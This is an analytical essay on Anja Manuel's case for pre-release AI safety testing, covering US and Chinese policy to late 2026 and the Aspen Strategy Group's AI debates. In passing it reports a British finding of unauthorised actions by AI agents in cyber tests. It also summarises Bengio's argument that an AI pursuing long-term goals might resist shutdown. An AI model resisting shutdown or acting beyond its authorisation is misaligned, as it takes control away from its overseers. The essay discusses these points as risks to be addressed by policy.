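Manuel sees no conflict between testing and competition. On the 2025 panel she gave the Trump administration "an enormous amount of credit" for making power plants easier to build and for trying to speed drones through the Pentagon's bureaucracy, and a few minutes later she called for safety tests. Testing is compatible with competition if the tests are short and cover few models. Slow permits for power plants hold back the whole industry, whereas a test delays the release of one model, and its developer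 can keep training the next.

If American models are only three or four months ahead, a month's delay for testing still uses up much of their lead in the market, though little of their lead in research.

She also reported that Chinese scientists were "deeply worried" about the same dangers. Public evidence supports her. In February 2025 China launched what it described as a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University discussed a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests. Those agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, however, and it is easier to demand proof of safety when the products are American. Worried scholars also cannot compel Chinese companies to act.

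Beijing already evaluates models before release. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, compares Washington's newer efforts with the Chinese system. But the rules China introduced in 2023 dealt in large part with political content, so a Chinese model could pass and still help someone build a weapon. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. As the name suggests, each country can work on the problem without waiting for a joint regime, which suits Manuel's position.

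If China does not test for the dangers on her list, American tests do much less to prevent misuse. Someone who can't get help from an American model can download a Chinese one. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as cheap, strong at coding, open to download and lacking guardrails. Nobody can recall downloaded copies. Since the best open models trail closed ones by months, American testing alone would mainly delay misuse by months. Software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses before attackers find them, but the delay would help less against biological weapons because those defences take longer to build.

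Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes to narrow the gap by requiring models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before they can enter the American market. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part and remove the unfairness to American developers, but it would not stop a criminal who already has a copy of a model.

Manuel's argument is stronger for accidents. Keeping an American model under control protects people whether or not China does the same, although an accident with a Chinese model could still harm them.

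### How American policy compared in December 2026

By the end of 2026 the Trump administration had accepted much of the case for testing, but not for making it mandatory. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting speed first to beat China. An executive order followed, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In August the White House decided to keep its framework for vetting models secret (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), so the public cannot tell what tests a model has passed.

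The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, is also voluntary. Semafor called it "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

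Unlike Manuel's proposal, the accord also covers companies' internal controls, which matter for models still in the laboratory. But companies can withdraw from it, and auditors they hire have a reason to please them.

Government testers also have a problem with independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally answering to a White House office. Mandatory testing would make this more serious, because politicians could use the tests to favour one company or punish another. Manuel's proposal needs a tester independent enough of the White House to be credible.

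Three proposals in Congress would go further than the accord, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so the government could act when a model failed a test. None would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released and is the closest of the three to drug regulation.

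The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes well beyond what Manuel would call limited. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a combination close to the one Guerreiro and colleagues favoured. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for developers to release several more generations of models.

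## How the Aspen Strategy Group took up AI, and her part in it

Manuel published an op-ed making her case for testing after her organisation, the Aspen Strategy Group, held a closed workshop on AI in July 2024. The group's press release, *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024), lists the op-ed among the articles that participants wrote for outside outlets after the meeting, so the op-ed appeared between late July and mid-October. The other participants' articles show how far they shared her views.

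### From China to AI

The group took up AI through its work on China. At its 2019 workshop, seventy legislators, officials, scholars, journalists and executives discussed policy towards Beijing. The Aspen Strategy Group (2020) published the papers as *The Struggle for Power*, with a foreword in which Nye and Rice explained the choice of subject. Eighteen people wrote for the volume, including Manuel and Pavneet Singh, her co-author on the technology race. Kurt Campbell and Kathleen Hicks also contributed, and both held senior posts under Biden about a year later.

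By 2023 the workshop's theme was technology. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023) lists six original essays on subjects including public diplomacy and arms control, none with AI in its title. AI came in through articles that participants published elsewhere. In August 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, proposed a simple way to regulate powerful AI models in The Washington Post, and Gary Marcus asked whether generative AI might be a dud. In September Jeff Alstott testified to the Senate about how the government should prepare for advanced technologies.

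People in the group's circle were thus debating rules for powerful models about a year before Manuel's op-ed. She joined the debate early. The Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a July panel she sat on with Google's Kent Walker and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office. But she may have learned as much from these meetings as she contributed.

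### How the 2024 workshop became public argument

The workshop ran from 19 to 22 July 2024, starting the day the public Forum ended. More than fifty people attended, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024). They discussed the electricity and infrastructure that AI needs, changing threats, what the Pentagon should buy, and unmanned weapons.

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison writes in *The National Insecurity of AI* that he took fifty pages of notes on the off-the-record discussions. He published six "initial takeaways" in his own name, and other participants did much the same. On 16 October the group released *Intelligent Defense*, a collection of fifteen essays and op-eds. Seven people had written original papers for it, and seven others, including Manuel, had published in outside outlets. The remaining piece came from Doug Beck and Radha Plumb,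 both Pentagon officials at the time.

Joseph Nye wrote his contribution for Project Syndicate, which supplies columns to newspapers around the world, and a Saudi paper reprinted it as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*. The column described the group's meeting, what it had discussed and what Nye concluded, but did not identify who had disagreed with him. More than thirty participants wrote nothing for the collection, so it is a poor guide to what the participants as a whole thought.

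### Where the 2024 authors disagreed

The widest gap was between Yoshua Bengio and Walker. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, and advises the British testing institute that Manuel admires. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a broad range of mental skills.

Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, explains why he thinks people could quickly lose control of AI. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the same chips can then run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. If those workers can do AI research, they could help produce systems smarter than people sooner. A system with almost any long-term goal is also more likely to reach it if nobody turns it off, so it might resist being shut down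 even though no one gave it self-preservation as a goal.

He names four dangers: attacks by adversaries, damage to democracy, a few people or states gaining overwhelming power, and machines that nobody controls. His main point is that a remedy for one can worsen another. Racing to build AGI before an adversary does might help with the first danger, but he thinks it could greatly increase the other three. This directly challenges Manuel's view that the United States can race China while testing its models. A short test before release would do little about the concentration of power and would not slow the race.

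Bengio's proposals go far beyond hers. He wants heavy spending on safety research and enough government control to keep advanced models secure, perhaps through a partnership that puts the leading companies' work under state protection. He also wants treaties and a jointly governed network of non-profit laboratories in several countries. He concedes that there is no reliable way yet to verify an AI treaty, but he thinks features built into chips might provide one.

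In *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity* (2024), Walker asked America to approach AI as it had approached the space race in the 1960s. He said that companies needed no subsidies, only rules that encourage progress. He wanted regulators to look at what AI systems produce and step in where harm occurs. Each sector's regulators would handle AI in that sector, as banking regulators would in banking, with technical help from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He opposed a single AI agency, which he compared to a "Department of Engines".

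That comparison works well for a model that approves loans, but less well for the dangers on Manuel's list, because no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen, and intervening after the harm would be too late. Walker would also expect developers to use reasonable development processes and be honest about a model's limits, while the businesses and people who use the model would answer for misuse they control. Google would benefit from that division of responsibility as a developer, but it would have to answer for more in the products it builds on its own models.

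Like Walker, Manuel wants America to lead, and like Bengio, she wants a government check before release. But her comparison with the Food and Drug Administration suggests the kind of agency Walker rejects.

David Ignatius, a columnist at The Washington Post, called his piece "No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos". The Manhattan Project was the whole state-run effort to build the atomic bomb, and Los Alamos was the laboratory that designed it. The title suggests a public research centre without a government takeover of the industry, which is close to the partnership Bengio considered.

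Allison questioned the best-informed people at the workshop and concluded that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are or what to do about them. He recommended studying the first decade of nuclear weapons, when even hard-headed officials proposed ideas that now look startling. Henry Stimson, for example, who had led the War Department through the Second World War, advised President Truman to share the American nuclear monopoly with Britain and Stalin's Soviet Union.

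Bengio also admits deep uncertainty, but he argues that the possible damage justifies caution even if a catastrophe is unlikely. The two men differ mainly over what a government should do while it is uncertain. Manuel's proposal partly answers Allison, because tests would provide some of the missing knowledge, though more about what a model can do than about how likely anyone is to misuse it.

A third of the collection dealt with the more practical problem of getting new technology into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, wrote "America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech". David Petraeus wrote with Andy Yakulis on what the Pentagon should learn from Ukraine. Their aim is in tension with Bengio's warning that pressure from a military arms race could make developers careless.

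In Project Syndicate's *AI and National Security*, Nye concluded that policymakers need to move faster. He thought the risks from existing, narrower AI already deserved more attention, however long AGI might take. Nearly everyone in the collection could agree with him, because he did not specify which policies to speed up.

Manuel presented the collection as more united than it was. "Our authors show that it is possible to both innovate and regulate responsibly", she said in the press release. Her summary fits her own essay and Walker's, though Walker's has a much looser idea of regulation. It does not fit the views of Allison, who thought no one knew what to do, or Bengio, who thought no highly reliable method of building safe AI yet existed. Manuel also discussed the collection on the podcast *Navigating National Security in the age of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International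 Studies, a Washington think tank.

### AI in the programmes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 AI became part of a larger subject, China. The group listed six sessions for its workshop on the country, including one on technological rivalry. The resulting collection, *Meeting China Anew* (2025), has an introduction and eleven articles. Only Walker's article has AI in its title, and he argued that Americans would secure their lead by using AI as well as inventing it. Manuel signed the introduction with Rice and Burns but wrote no article of her own.

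She was more visible at public events. The Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025) lists her on the panel where she forecast Chinese parity, and at a lunchtime talk with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, about *Genesis*, the book on AI he wrote with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. A separate panel on AI and national security included employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A year later she was on neither of the Forum's two main AI panels. Besides her interview with Greer, the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists her on a panel about the Indo-Pacific. Some of the AI speakers' remarks went against her testing proposal. The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 ASF* (2026) quotes David van Weel, the Dutch justice minister, complaining that his country was behind in using AI partly because "we've been scaring people about AI", and because it had regulated too soon.

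Talal Al Kaissi of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said that a country relying only on defence and export controls would not win the race. Manuel similarly prefers moving faster to slowing a rival down. G42 also has a commercial interest in the argument because it needs American chips.

The workshop's theme changed from AI to the Western Hemisphere in 2026. The theme changes every summer, so this does not mean that the members had lost interest in AI. Manuel was still warning about AI-enabled cyberwarfare that month, which suggests that her priorities can differ from the workshop's theme.

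### AI in the talks with Beijing

The group has also discussed AI with China, though there is little public record of it. The Aspen Strategy Group's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* (2023), which summarizes the November 2023 meeting with the Central Party School, mentions security and trade but not AI. Nye and Manuel led the American delegation to the next meeting, in Beijing in April 2024. The Aspen Strategy Group's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024* (2024) lists "emerging technologies" among the subjects of concern. Its examples of possible cooperation are fentanyl, climate change and people-to-people exchanges.

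In *US-China cooperation remains possible*, Nye (2024) lists AI as the fourth of seven areas where the two sides might work together. Both delegations thought AI needed private talks, particularly about its military uses. A retired Chinese general said that arms control was unlikely, but that the two countries could try to understand each other's concepts and doctrine, and what keeping humans in control would mean.

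That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement overlaps with the general's subject, but the two governments had committed to official talks on AI before the delegations met, and no public evidence connects the delegations to the agreement.

Nye, who died in 2025, called the Beijing meeting the sixth between the two institutions. The Aspen Strategy Group lists only four meetings, none later than the one in Beijing.

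Some conservatives object to holding such talks. The American Spectator's *Joseph Nye, Useful Idiot* mocked Nye for writing as if people from a party school could speak for themselves. Nye reported that the Chinese participants repeated their government's positions on the contentious issues. But they are worth talking to because they are close enough to the government to carry a message back.

### The dispute over the 2025 Forum

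The most public attack on the group came from the Pentagon, which withdrew its speakers the day before the July 2025 Forum opened. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Forum's values did not align with the department's. The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, accused the Forum of promoting "the evil of globalism" and of inviting former officials who were "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home". Hegseth shared a headline about the withdrawal with the comment "Correct", according to Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025).

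The organisers replied that they had welcomed senior officials from both parties for more than a decade and had invited several cabinet-level members of the Trump administration. They said they would miss the Pentagon, "but our invitations remain open".

Air Force Times' *Pentagon yanks speakers from Aspen Security Forum, blasts its values* (2025) names nine of the withdrawn speakers. They included the navy secretary, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific and Doug Beck, one of the 2024 authors. The officials had been due to discuss AI and national security, among other subjects. The panel on that subject went ahead with a former congressman and the two company representatives, but no one from the government. Evan Anderson, who attended, wrote in *SITREP* that the companies' appearance "mostly read as a complaint that people don't trust their products".

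Wilson's charge of hatred for the president is hard to reconcile with the programme, which included Esper and two other officials from Trump's first term, as well as his serving envoy for hostages. Jon Kelly, the county Republican chairman, made a milder but more convincing criticism when he told The Aspen Times that the Forum promotes one view of the world, "liberal internationalism". People from both parties can share that view. Manuel's plan for competing with China assumes that alliances make America stronger, and former secretaries of state and defence from either party are unlikely to question that assumption.

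Anderson considered the Forum valuable and thought the withdrawal hurt the Pentagon most, but he made a related complaint. He described many of the policymakers there as an "old guard" unready for new military technology, and noticed that they said little about their responsibility for the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For AI, the equivalent danger is that officials and large companies get used to each other's assumptions. Walker spoke alongside Manuel in 2023 and 2025 and wrote for the 2024 and 2025 collections, so he has been about as regular a contributor on AI at Aspen as she has.

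The breach had partly healed by 2026. No serving Pentagon leader was on the agenda, but three of the speakers withdrawn in 2025 came after leaving their posts. Robert Lighthizer, chairman of the new Defense Policy Board, also spoke, as did the chief executive of the conservative broadcaster Newsmax.

### How much of this was Manuel's doing

Manuel could shape the group's work on AI because she directed the staff in 2023 and 2024, introduced the 2024 collection and wrote for it. By early May 2024, before the workshop met, the Financial Times had published her argument that America and Europe needed a strategy for the geopolitical contest over AI (Aspen Strategy Group, *The Weekly Leaf*, 2024).

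The most specific evidence is in the group's own documents. In its account of the workshop, the group calls on the government to set "guardrails to address the unique security threats posed by AI", and Manuel used the same words in the October press release. Staff may have drafted both, but the group's official description and its director's public position were the same on this point.

It is much less clear that the group took up AI because of her. ChatGPT had drawn intense public attention to the technology by 2023, and Britain held its Bletchley Park summit that year. Almost any director would have proposed AI for a national-security workshop in 2024. The co-chairs also help set the group's direction, as Nye and Rice did in 2019, before Manuel was executive director, and the members have strong views and platforms of their own.

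She also did not persuade the authors to support mandatory testing. The Aspen Strategy Group states that the essays do not reflect the views of all participants, the group or the Aspen Institute. This disclaimer is more than a formality, because the authors disagreed so much. She probably had more influence over who came and how the group presented the subject than over what the authors concluded.

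Evidence of an effect on policy is weaker still. Anderson says that his organisation once took material on Chinese theft of intellectual property to officials at Aspen and that "it worked", but he does not name a decision that changed. Serving officials wrote for the 2024 project, including Senator Chris Coons on deepfakes and Beck and Plumb on deploying AI. But officials who write about their own work may be explaining policies they already have, so their essays cannot show that the workshop changed anything.

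In December 2025, Manuel moderated a private discussion in Washington with Andy Baker, the deputy national security adviser, about the administration's new security strategy, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *The Weekly Leaf* (2025). This is the clearest recent example of her access. That same month, the administration approved the H200 chip sales she opposed.
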